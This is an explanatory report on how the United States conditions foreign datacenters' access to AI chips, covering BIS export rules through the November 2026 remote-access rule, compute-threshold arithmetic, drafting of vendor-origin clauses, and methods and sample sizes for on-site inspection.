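# Verifying the Origin of Hardware and Software in Foreign Datacenters as a Condition of Access to AI Chips

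## What the conditions are and what they are meant to prevent

The United States controls exports of the chips used to train and run large AI models, and it uses that control to set terms for the foreign datacenters that receive them. An operator in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia that wants the chips may have to tell the US government who its customers are and how it guards the site, keep certain manufacturers' equipment out of the building, and let American officials inspect the site. A supply-chain condition is a requirement that an operator accepts in return for access to AI chips, covering what its datacenter contains, who made the hardware and software, or how the operator protects the site. Checking one usually means establishing provenance, the documented origin and handling of a piece of hardware or software from its maker to the place where it runs.

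### Chips, servers and licences

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The best known are graphics processors (GPUs) such as the H100, which the American company Nvidia designs in California and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes. Buyers seldom handle a bare chip, because a server builder typically mounts eight accelerators in one machine with ordinary processors, memory, network cards, power supplies and a management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians operate the server remotely.

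A datacenter holds hundreds or thousands of these servers, connected by switches and cables. The export-controlled accelerators therefore sit among equipment from many makers in several countries. Most of these devices contain firmware, the low-level software that runs before and beneath the operating system.

According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the President to regulate exports and directs the Commerce Department to do most of the work. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this work. It issues export licences, each of which gives permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient, and it can attach conditions to them. The rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Under the foreign direct product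 rule, they also cover certain goods made abroad with US technology, including chips that never enter the United States.

Governments accept the conditions because few have a comparable domestic supply of chips. A Gulf or South-East Asian state may have the land, electricity and money for a datacenter but no company that can design a leading accelerator. In May 2025 the US dropped a set of planned controls in response to complaints from countries that they were being shut out of technology they needed for AI, according to AFP's *US reverses Biden-era export controls on advanced AI chips* (2025). These governments still have some bargaining power because the Chinese company Huawei also sells its Ascend accelerators.

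### Diversion and tampering

Conditions on datacenters are meant to prevent two different things, and much confusion about them comes from treating the two as one.

Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip, after legal export, to a place or user not authorised to have it. For example, a company in Kuala Lumpur might lawfully buy a hundred servers, install them, show them to a visiting official, and then sell them to a broker who ships them to Shenzhen in crates labelled as ordinary computers. The servers would have no defect, but their new holder would not be authorised to have them.

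Tampering is an unauthorised change to hardware, firmware or software, before delivery or on site. For example, someone in a warehouse could load altered firmware onto a server's management controller. The server would still arrive at the right address and look and work like the others in its rack, but an outsider could use it to copy the AI model of any company that rents it.

An operator has its own reasons to want the problem found if someone else has altered its equipment, but an operator that diverts chips will try to defeat the check. Someone who has diverted chips may also alter the firmware that reports a chip's identity, so that the missing hardware seems to be in place.

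A ban on named vendors mainly addresses tampering. Keeping Huawei's switches and storage out of a datacenter closes one route by which the company, or a government able to compel it, might reach the data passing through. But a datacenter with no Chinese equipment can still sell its accelerators to a smuggler or rent them to a customer in Beijing. The ban has only a weak, indirect link to these risks, because it keeps out the vendor's maintenance engineers and because an operator with close ties to Chinese suppliers may also have close ties to Chinese buyers. Customer checks and stock counts address these risks more directly. Even against tampering, the ban offers only partial protection, because it screens equipment by manufacturer and would allow an approved company's switch that someone had altered in transit.

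### How the US rules developed, 2022 to 2026

BIS imposed its first controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and widened them in October 2023. The 2023 version extended the controls to destinations in Country Groups D:1 and D:4 of the export regulations. D:4 includes the Gulf states, so a datacenter company there now needed US permission for each purchase of leading accelerators. The 2023 version also required a licence for exports to any country if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which lists the countries under US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

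The validated end user programme for datacenters was BIS's answer to that burden. A validated end user is an operator that BIS approves in advance, after which suppliers can ship to it without a licence for each consignment. BIS already ran such a programme for companies in India and China, and extended it to datacenters on 2 October 2024 through *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. Datacenters in D:5 countries could not apply. Everyone else had to submit a long file:

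- the datacenter's current and potential customers, and its dealings with companies on US sanctions and export blacklists;
- physical security, staff access, cybersecurity and the layout of the network;
- a supply-chain risk plan to "ensure no prohibited technology enters the environment" and keep prohibited vendors out of the supply chain.

The applicant also had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials, and its national government had to assure the US government that the chips would be used safely and securely. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then judged the application. After approval, the operator had to send BIS a report every six months, which could cover its stock of controlled items, when they arrived, who received them, and how and for which customers it was using the computing power. It could move the chips within the country only to another of its own authorised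 sites.

Most of the items on that list are meant to prevent diversion. The supply-chain plan, the only item concerned with who made the rest of the equipment, is listed beside the cybersecurity plan and has the same purpose. The notice did not set the binding terms. BIS would set them in a letter to each successful applicant, based on the risks of that case, so two validated operators could face different obligations.

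Three months later, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended licence requirements worldwide with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It set light rules for a small group of allies, kept China and other embargoed countries shut out, and limited computing power for the more than 120 remaining countries. It also controlled exports of certain AI models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For datacenters, it split the validated end user programme into "universal" and "national" versions and added vetting guidelines, Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the regulations, which set out supply-chain terms in far more detail than the 2024 notice had.

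Companies never had to comply with those detailed terms. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. The same day, it warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Huawei Ascend models, risks breaking US export controls, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It also advised chip sellers on how to spot diversion. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, sellers were to get a signed statement from the datacenter that the buyer may operate there and that the site can run the servers, and to look more closely at any site able to power more than 10 megawatts of servers.

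For the next eighteen months, the printed regulations differed from those applied in practice. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that the supplement was still in the code in August 2026, although BIS had disowned it. Lawyers treated provisions older than the AI Diffusion Rule as still in force. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Initiates Rescission of AI Diffusion Framework* advised that the universal and national categories no longer applied but that the datacenter programme of October 2024 "remains intact". Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS reasoned the same way in 2026, when it told exporters that the licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters still applied everywhere because it predated the rule.

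Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), dated 15 January, let exporters apply to sell chips below a set performance level, such as Nvidia's H200, to China on published conditions. According to the law firm Pillsbury, these include testing of chip samples by an independent laboratory in the United States, a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to American customers, and a review of the recipient's physical security and screening of remote users.

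### The rule of 19 November 2026

The current framework took effect on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It is an interim final rule, so it is already binding while BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's terminology.

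Its main new element concerns computing power rented remotely. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy a rack of accelerators could therefore rent the same rack in Johor. Renting gave the company much of what it would have gained from diverted chips, although no chips were diverted.

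Anyone sending advanced accelerators to a datacenter anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the datacenter will supply significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. Computing for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or posts to show users of shops and social media, is exempt.

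The licence requirement continues to apply after delivery. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that a datacenter which starts with permitted customers and later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators already above the threshold on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The firm regards some of BIS's claims about the legality of those older arrangements as contestable, which is unsurprising given the position BIS had taken since 2009.

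The rule also requires licences for advanced accelerators going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Shipments to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports. The rule restores the older requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and tightens the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make on chip designers in certain countries. It also removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the code, including the controls on model weights.

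### How many chips is 12,000,000?

Total processing performance, or TPP, is the measure of chip computing power in the US rules. For a given chip, one takes the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, and multiplies by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

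Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* quotes a January 2025 White House estimate that equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips. At about 15,800 TPP per chip, 12 million TPP is again about 758 chips.

With eight chips per server, 758 H100s fill 95 servers, which take up a few rows of racks in one hall. Each server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the group needs around one megawatt, a tenth of the level at which the May 2025 guidance called for sellers to examine a site more closely. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200 is rated at about 36,000 TPP, so 334 of them are enough.

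The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so the cluster's total TPP was about 32 million, or 2.7 times the threshold. A customer just under the threshold could have done the same training run in a little under three times as long.

The threshold applies to a single datacenter or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share work as one system. An operator therefore cannot stay under it by splitting a Chinese customer's computing between two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider now whether separating the buildings' networks would keep them under the threshold.

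### What is in force in December 2026

The published rules cover in detail where accelerators may go and who may use them, but include very little about the origin of anything else in the datacenter.

| Requirement | Where BIS set it out | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for accelerators going to listed countries, now including the five new ones | Export regulations, § 742.6 | In force |
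| Licence for datacenters supplying more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from D:5 countries or Macau | Export regulations, § 744.24 | In force; existing services have until 17 February 2027 |
| Warning against Huawei Ascend and similar chips | Guidance of May 2025 | Guidance on existing law, addressed to everyone |
| Supply-chain plan excluding prohibited vendors | Datacenter validated end user programme, October 2024 | Uncertain |
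| Detailed supply-chain guidelines, Supplement No. 10 | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Never enforced; belongs to the rule that BIS has rescinded |
| Security and vendor terms for a particular operator | Individual licences and approval letters | Binding on the holder; mostly unpublished |

The November rule requires due diligence on who owns customers, directly or indirectly, and where their parent companies are based. None of the changes that the Bureau of Industry and Security lists in its summary of the rule concerns who made the switches, servers or firmware around the accelerators. The Ascend warning does depend on origin, and it applies to equipment in foreign datacenters. But it is based on the suspicion that Ascend chips were made in breach of US controls. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* describes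 this as a high probability that US technology, software or machinery went into them. The warning does not extend to a Huawei switch or a Chinese power supply.

It is less clear what happened to the validated end user programme. The November rule amends Part 748, which contains the programme. BIS describes the rescission as covering changes made by the AI Diffusion Rule, and the datacenter programme is three months older than that rule. On this reading, the October 2024 text is back in effect, including the supply-chain plan. However, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that BIS removed the datacenter framework from § 748.15 altogether. The source is an investor newsletter, and elsewhere it describes the deletion as removing one of the programme's caps, which would be a much smaller change. This is weak evidence on a point of law, but it is specific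 enough that nobody should rely on the programme without reading the amended section.

The programme was always optional, a faster route for operators that chose to apply. Even if it survives intact, no foreign datacenter has to give the US government a supply-chain plan merely because it holds American accelerators. The obligation arises when an operator applies for validated status or an ordinary licence and BIS sets the conditions for granting it.

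The conditions attached to ordinary licences are mostly secret. The Export Control Reform Act keeps licence applications and decisions confidential unless the government finds that release serves the national interest. US officials have said publicly that the large approvals for Gulf operators carry security and reporting conditions, but the licences remain unpublished. Two operators in the same city may therefore have to prove quite different things about their equipment to the US government, and a bank lending to either of them, or a supplier hoping to sell it switches, cannot look up the terms.

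## Turning a condition into claims that can be checked

A condition such as "no Chinese equipment" is too vague for an inspector to check. It leaves open whether a switch from a Chinese company's factory in Thailand counts, whether a Chinese chip inside an American switch counts, and whether the operator may keep using equipment it already owns. Whoever writes the condition has to settle these questions in the text before anyone can check it, and the answers largely determine how much the check costs and what it can find.

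The fullest published attempt is Supplement No. 10. Although it belonged to the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule, it remains useful as a model text.

### What the January 2025 terms required

In BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, the supplement's formal title (VEU stands for validated end user), the main provision on origin is paragraph 3. It required an operator to demonstrate that it had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on these products:

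- advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, from companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China;
- "advanced networking equipment" from the same companies, which the paragraph identifies by four codes from the US export control list. The codes take in equipment that links computers together at high speed, some telecommunications equipment, and equipment with encryption functions;
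- equipment and services that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, lists as security risks, among them network equipment from Huawei and ZTE and cameras from Hikvision and Dahua.

This improved on the October 2024 datacenter rule, which required applicants to keep out "prohibited vendors" but did not name them.

Paragraph 16 required the operator to agree on a shipment security plan with its chip supplier, use vetted carriers, and keep a "positive chain of custody", which normally means that each person who takes charge of the goods signs for them. The operator also had to inspect and count the goods on arrival and report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days.

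For the site itself, paragraph 14 required "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering". An assessor can test detection by altering a device and seeing whether the alarm goes off, but nobody can show that a mechanism will defeat every future attempt. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware controls on AI should aim for evidence of tampering, on the model of international nuclear inspections, and not promise absolute protection. A drafter who followed that advice would keep "detect" and drop "defeat".

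Paragraph 10 required a count of controlled chips at each facility every 1 February and 1 August. The operator had to report the quantities and types it had bought, transferred and installed, and to account for chips lost, damaged, moved or resold. Suppose an operator has received 8,240 accelerators. If 8,000 are in servers, 150 are in the spares room and 70 have gone back to the manufacturer as faulty, then:

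8,240 − 8,000 − 150 − 70 = 20 chips to explain

The arithmetic reveals carelessness and crude theft. But the paragraph called for quantities and types, not serial numbers, so an operator that sold 100 working accelerators and replaced them with 100 dead ones of the same model could still file a report with matching totals.

To support these requirements, paragraph 11 made operators keep records for five years, tell BIS if they stopped meeting any requirement, and cooperate with BIS audits. An operator that broke the terms could lose its approved status in one country or worldwide, and with it access to future chips.

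The terms also required an accredited outside assessor to certify each year that the datacenter met the security controls in paragraph 14. BIS took those controls from a catalogue by NIST, the US standards institute, using the set for high-risk systems plus nine extra controls. The catalogue has a control on provenance, SR-4, but it is in neither the high-risk set nor the nine additions. An operator could therefore pass every assessment without anyone independent checking who made its switches. For the provenance requirement in paragraph 3, the operator had to "demonstrate" compliance, but BIS did not specify how.

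### What a drafter has to decide

Paragraph 3 classifies a product by the headquarters of the company that produced it. The case for this is that a government can pressure a company's managers wherever its factories are, and a company can move final assembly to Vietnam much more easily than its head office. Headquarters are also easy to look up. The weakness is that a power supply made in Dongguan by a Taiwanese company passes the test, although someone would have much the same opportunity to alter it on the production line as in a Chinese-owned plant next door.

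A test based on place of manufacture deals with that problem, and customs papers already record a country of origin. But "made in" has more than one legal meaning. The American toolmaker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlicensed re-exports of chipmaking equipment, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The companies had moved assembly and testing to South Korea. BIS stated that their compliance staff then wrongly used "substantial transformation", a common test of origin for imports, to conclude that the machines were no longer American for export purposes. The dispute was about American origin, but a condition that excluded goods "made in China" without defining the phrase would risk the same mistake.

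A headquarters test also needs a rule about ownership. BIS's licence requirement for accelerators covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parents, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, but the dependency clause in paragraph 3 has no such wording. A switch maker based in Singapore and wholly owned by a Shenzhen group could argue that the clause does not cover it. If the drafter includes parents, the clause would also need to define how much ownership makes a company a parent. BIS chose 50 per cent in a 2025 rule that extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but has since suspended that rule through 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

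The drafter also has to choose whether the condition covers the whole firm, the site, or only a rack or network segment. Paragraph 14 applies to an operator's datacenters, but paragraph 3 applies to the operator, which it defines to include parents and subsidiaries. On a strict reading, a Gulf telecom company that opened a datacenter would also have to remove Huawei equipment from its mobile network. A condition on the whole firm limits the vendor's commercial hold over the operator, but it could cost billions of dollars and have little bearing on the accelerators. A condition on the site covers an area that an inspector can walk through in a day or two. A condition on the rack or network segment would let the operator keep a Chinese camera system on a separate network, but someone would have to test that the networks are separate.

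A rule could also apply below the level of the rack, to circuit boards or individual chips (dies). A server contains thousands of components, and its builder may change suppliers between production batches, so a rule covering every die would be almost impossible to check. A rule covering only the few chips that store or run firmware makes more sense. The November 2026 rule is a precedent for regulating parts inside a product. Morrison Foerster points out that it covers American accelerators even when they are built into a foreign-made machine, however small their share of the machine's value. This is workable because accelerators are expensive, few in number and easy to recognise.

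Another choice is whether the condition covers equipment an operator already owns or only new purchases. "Has eliminated" covers existing equipment and allows no transition period, which fits the security argument because any risk comes from the equipment running today. A ban on new purchases lets old switches reach the end of their working lives, and operators can usually document new purchases far better than equipment they bought eight years ago. A phase-out with a fixed date is a reasonable compromise. Whatever the date, the claim has to stay true afterwards. The October 2024 rule treated everything in an application as a continuing statement of fact, which the operator had to correct promptly if it changed.

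The hardest word to interpret in paragraph 3 is "dependencies", which BIS did not define. On the strictest reading, one Huawei switch in a corridor is a dependency. On a commercial reading, an operator depends on a supplier only if it could not replace it in reasonable time, so a company buying a tenth of its switches from a Chinese vendor would comply. On a security reading, a device would count if it can see customers' data or accept updates from its maker. The paragraph exempts very small Chinese shareholdings in some listed operators from reporting, but it has no similar exemption for small amounts of equipment. It is unclear whether an operator depends on Huawei if the local phone company that connects its site to the internet uses Huawei routers.

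For equipment that costs little to replace, a flat ban on its presence is the best of these options. An inspector can disprove a claim of compliance by finding a single item, while the commercial reading leads to an argument about what "reasonable time" means.

The last choice is whose statements to accept as evidence. Ansari finds that the compute reporting rules in the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures from the companies themselves, with no independent technical way to confirm them. He finds a similar gap in export controls, which assume that someone can verify a chip's use after the sale but provide no means of doing it. BIS (2026) divided the work more sensibly in its January rule on chip sales to China, under which the exporter certifies facts about its own business and an independent laboratory tests the chip. The same division would suit a datacenter. The operator can certify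 what it bought, and someone else should examine what is installed.

### Two regimes that rely on declarations

Two existing US regimes already check the origin of equipment on a large scale, and both do it mainly through signed statements.

Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, and from contracting with companies that use it. Bidders tick "does" or "does not" twice in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Covered Telecommunications Equipment or Services-Representation* (2020), part of the government's purchasing rulebook, once for whether they supply the banned equipment to the government and once for whether they use it themselves. They must first check the government's register of excluded suppliers. Bidders have had to make the statement annually since October 2020,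 according to the Federal Register (2020).

A company answering the question about its own use must make a "reasonable inquiry". The Federal Acquisition Regulation defines this as a search for information the company already has about who made the equipment, and the definition "excludes the need to include an internal or third-party audit". A company that never recorded who made its cameras can therefore search its files, find nothing, and honestly tick "does not". According to the procurement guide SamSearch (2026), a company that ticks "does" has to name the equipment and its maker and give the facts relevant to whether the use is allowed.

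Section 889 is more precise than paragraph 3 in that it applies where the banned equipment is a "substantial or essential component" of a system, meaning one the system needs to work properly. It also exempts services that connect to another company's network, and equipment that cannot redirect users' data or give visibility into it. A drafter could borrow these definitions for a datacenter condition and avoid much of the argument about the local phone company.

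The connected-vehicle rule that BIS published in January 2025 is more demanding. It bars imports and sales of cars with certain communication and automated-driving technology linked to China or Russia. The ban applies to software from model year 2027 and to hardware from model year 2030. The rule's test of origin combines headquarters and location. A company organised under Chinese law counts as Chinese, so the ban covers parts made by an American supplier's Chinese subsidiary.

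Carmakers and importers must file a declaration of conformity with BIS. In it they identify the vehicles or hardware concerned and certify that they have not knowingly broken the ban and have carried out due diligence on their suppliers. They must keep the supporting records for ten years and produce them if BIS asks. BIS's 2024 draft would also have required companies to submit bills of materials, the lists of parts in each product, with the declaration, but BIS dropped that requirement after industry objected.

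The vehicle rule's definition of covered software leaves out firmware. This gap would matter much more in a datacenter, because firmware is one of the main places where someone would hide an alteration in a server.

Declarations cost the government very little, and they work reasonably well on companies with contracts and assets in the United States, since a false statement to a federal agency can lead to damages or prosecution. But a foreign datacenter operator may have few American assets to lose. The main penalty available to BIS is to stop the operator's supply of chips, which is serious for an operator planning to expand but much less so for one that already has its chips and intends to sell them. A declaration like the one Section 889 requires might be enough for cameras, where the operator gains little by lying, but it would be weak evidence of where the accelerators are.

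### A hall of 1,000 servers

A hypothetical hall of 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each would hold 8,000 accelerators. If each server had two main processors and six power supplies, a common design, the hall would also hold 2,000 main processors and 6,000 power supplies.

The network needs more arithmetic. Suppose that every accelerator has its own network port, and that the operator uses 64-port switches in three layers, with enough links between layers for all the accelerators to communicate at full speed. Each switch in the bottom layer uses half its ports for accelerators and half for the layer above:

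- bottom layer: 8,000 ÷ 32 = 250 switches
- middle layer: 250 switches
- top layer: 8,000 ÷ 64 = 125 switches

That makes 625 switches and 24,000 links (8,000 below each layer). Longer links run over optical fibre, with an optical module at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. If every link were optical, the hall's 48,000 link ends would need 24,000 modules of the type that serves two ports. Copper cables on the shortest links would reduce the number of modules.

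The table applies paragraph 3 to each class of equipment. The makers are typical examples.

| Equipment | Typical makers | Does paragraph 3 cover Chinese versions? | Evidence that would settle the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators (8,000) | Nvidia and AMD, with chips from TSMC; Huawei in China | Yes, above the performance threshold | Serial numbers matched to the manufacturer's sales records |
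| Main processors (2,000) | Intel, AMD, Nvidia; Hygon in China | Generally no; ordinary processors fall below the threshold | Model identity read from the chip |
| Switches (625) | Nvidia, Arista, Cisco; Huawei, H3C and Ruijie in China | Yes for Huawei and ZTE; for others, only if the model falls under a listed code | Invoice, model and serial number, confirmed by the maker |
| Optical modules (up to 24,000 or so) | Coherent, Lumentum; InnoLight and Eoptolink in China | Usually no, unless the maker is on the FCC list | Supplier's factory records; opening a sample |
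| Management controllers (1,000 or more) | ASPEED and Nuvoton, both Taiwanese | No | Server builder's parts list; inspection of the board |
| Power supplies (6,000) | Delta and Lite-On, both Taiwanese, often from factories in China | Generally no | Label and serial number; supplier's factory records |
| Cameras (perhaps 200) | Axis, Hanwha, Bosch; Hikvision and Dahua in China | Yes for Hikvision and Dahua, in security uses | Opening the camera, since other brands resell these makers' products |
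| Building controls (a few hundred) | Siemens, Schneider Electric, Honeywell; Huawei for some power and cooling systems | Unclear for Huawei; otherwise no | Contractor's equipment list and a walk through the plant rooms |

The clause clearly covers Chinese accelerators, some Chinese switches and two brands of camera. The operator of this hall bought its accelerators, and probably its switches, from Nvidia, so it could meet most of paragraph 3 by replacing some cameras.

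Optical modules are the most numerous item in the table, and the Chinese companies InnoLight and Eoptolink are among the world's largest suppliers, with factories in Thailand as well as China. Manufacturers usually classify these modules under an export control code that paragraph 3 does not list, so the clause does not cover them. If "dependency" means being unable to run the hall without a supplier, the modules are probably the largest dependency in the building.

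Omitting optical modules is easier to defend if the concern is tampering. A module has a small processor and some memory, but it has no network address of its own and would be hard to use for stealing data. A malicious one could more plausibly be made to fail at a bad moment. The management controller, by contrast, can remotely restart the server, replace its firmware and view its screen. Its usual makers are Taiwanese, so a ban on Chinese makers would usually exclude nothing, and it is more useful to check what firmware the controller runs. A drafter would therefore start with the controllers if worried about espionage and with the modules if worried about a Chinese embargo on parts.

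A checkable version of the network clause might run as follows:

*On 1 February 2027, no switch or optical module installed in Hall A, or held as a spare for it, was made by a company whose headquarters or majority owner is in Macau or a D:5 country. The operator will give BIS the maker, model and serial number of each unit, with the supplier's invoice, and will let an accredited assessor open any unit.*

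The claim specifies the date, the place, the ownership test and the evidence, and a single InnoLight module would disprove it. Many operators could not truthfully sign it today without replacing thousands of parts, so a drafter who wanted it would need to allow time for Coherent, Lumentum and others to supply replacements.

A technician could quickly collect the evidence remotely, because each of the 24,000 optical modules stores its maker's name and serial number in memory that can be read through the switches and servers. However, resellers routinely rewrite those fields so that a cheaper module will work in a branded switch. The resulting list would therefore show the name last written to each module, which may not be its maker's. Confirming the maker would require checking the supplier's records or looking inside the casing.

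## Inspecting the site

Operators can sign false declarations, so BIS also inspects sites. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits the buyer's premises after delivery and checks that the exported goods are there. BIS did this for aircraft parts and machine tools long before AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out a procedure for datacenters, most of which is ordinary auditing. Inspection is difficult because an operator that has sold its chips will prepare for the visit.

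### Before the visit

An American official has no right to enter a building in Johor or Abu Dhabi. The operator may have accepted visits as a condition of its licence, but the host government also has to agree, and it may want its own official present. Some governments stall, and for years China let BIS make very few checks. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS begins putting the company on its Unverified List, which ends the company's access to licence exemptions. After another 60 days it begins moving the company to the Entity List, the main US export blacklist. The policy penalises companies for their governments' refusals, but it seems to have had some effect. In August 2023 BIS took 27 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing checks on them.

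The next step is to check the declared inventory. Avellar and Grunewald would have the operator send the export licence, the end-use statement, a list of chips with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the shipping and receiving logs. The inspector compares these with the exporter's invoices and the carrier's records to catch discrepancies before anyone travels to the site, such as a consignment of 1,000 servers of which only 900 arrived.

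BIS's own files are of limited use to an inspector because licence applications and export filings record everything ever shipped to a buyer, not what it holds today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, which BIS required only of datacenters in its validated end user programme. Even without an inventory list, an inspector who knows that a buyer received several thousand accelerators can see whether the building could hold them. The electricity bill is also a good check, because a thousand eight-accelerator servers need about 10 megawatts at full load and few operators leave such machines idle.

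A surprise visit gives the operator no time to stage anything, but visas, escorts and host-government consent make surprise rare abroad. The practical compromise is to announce the visit but withhold the details. If the operator has several sites, the inspector can wait until the evening before to name the one to be visited, and nobody outside the inspection team should know which machines are in the sample.

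The operator should also send in advance the names and credentials of everyone who will guide the inspectors, so that the inspectors can check them at the door. A false guide can steer inspectors away from rooms the operator wants to hide. In the Super Micro case described below, prosecutors allege that one of the accused acted as a false guide.

### In the building

On arrival, the inspector uses random numbers to draw two samples. For the first, the inspector should pick 60 serial numbers from the list and ask to see those machines, which can reveal missing chips. For the second, the inspector should pick 60 rack positions, record whatever is there, and look it up in the list. Only the second sample can reveal equipment that the operator never declared, such as a banned switch.

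Reading serial numbers takes longer than it may seem, because the accelerators are inside the server, under large metal coolers. An inspector who reads only the label on the server's case has not checked the eight chips that the licence covers. To get the chips' own serial numbers, the inspector must either open the server or run a software command while it is on.

Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether the equipment works and check its labels for signs of tampering. In a working datacenter the machines are already on, so an inspector can restart a few of them from the inspector's own storage drive, so that the results do not come from software the operator prepared. The inspector can then run a short calculation with a known completion time. A cheaper card with an H100 label would take several times as long as a real H100. Altered firmware might still report a false identity,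 and the two researchers recommend cryptographic checks of a powered-on chip as confirmation.

A seal is useful only on a machine that has been tested. Once a machine has passed, the inspector can put a numbered seal across its case and check only the seal on the next visit. Repairs would break some seals. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a hall of 8,000 accelerators would need about 36 replacements a year, few enough for the operator to explain each one.

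The inspector photographs the sampled machines, with the time and place embedded in each image, and writes a report that lists the serial numbers checked, the discrepancies, the operator's explanations and any follow-up needed. In Avellar and Grunewald's scheme, the report goes into a BIS database and is considered when the operator's licence comes up for renewal.

A failed inspection does not prove a crime, so an investigation usually follows. If it confirms a violation, BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, deny it licences or blacklist it. To imprison anyone, the Justice Department must obtain an indictment and then take the person into custody, often by extradition. The server builder is usually not liable for what a reseller does with its machines unless it knew about the plan or deliberately avoided finding out.

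### What a visit shows about excluded vendors

Walking through the halls is a fairly good way to check compliance with a ban on equipment from named makers. Switches carry their maker's name on the front, and the 1,000-server hall described earlier has 625 of them. Two people dividing the switches between them, at a minute each, could check them all in a little over five hours. They can also read the devices' network addresses. Each maker registers its own address prefixes, so a Huawei switch in another company's casing would normally still have a Huawei prefix.

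The operator might remove prohibited equipment before the visit. This leaves traces, such as empty rack spaces, loose cables, and settings on the remaining switches that still contain the missing device's name. Removing a switch that carries live traffic also disrupts the network, so this tactic is more attractive for cameras and spare equipment than for core network equipment.

An inspector learns much less about what is inside the servers. The label on an American server does not show who made its circuit boards, the small chips on them, or the code in its management controller, and a technician would have to take apart a sample in a laboratory to find out. A visit to one site also cannot show whether an operator meets a condition that covers the whole company, like the one in the January 2025 terms. On both points, the inspector has only the operator's purchasing records.

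### How many machines to check

Suppose that a share *d* of the declared machines is missing or false, and that the inspector checks *n* of them at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − *d* of landing on a good machine, so the probability that all of them do, and the inspector notices nothing, is

(1 − *d*)^*n*

To have 95 per cent confidence of catching at least one bad machine, the inspector needs this to be no more than 0.05, which gives

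*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *d*)

For small values of *d* that is close to 3 ÷ *d*.

| Share missing or false | Random checks for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

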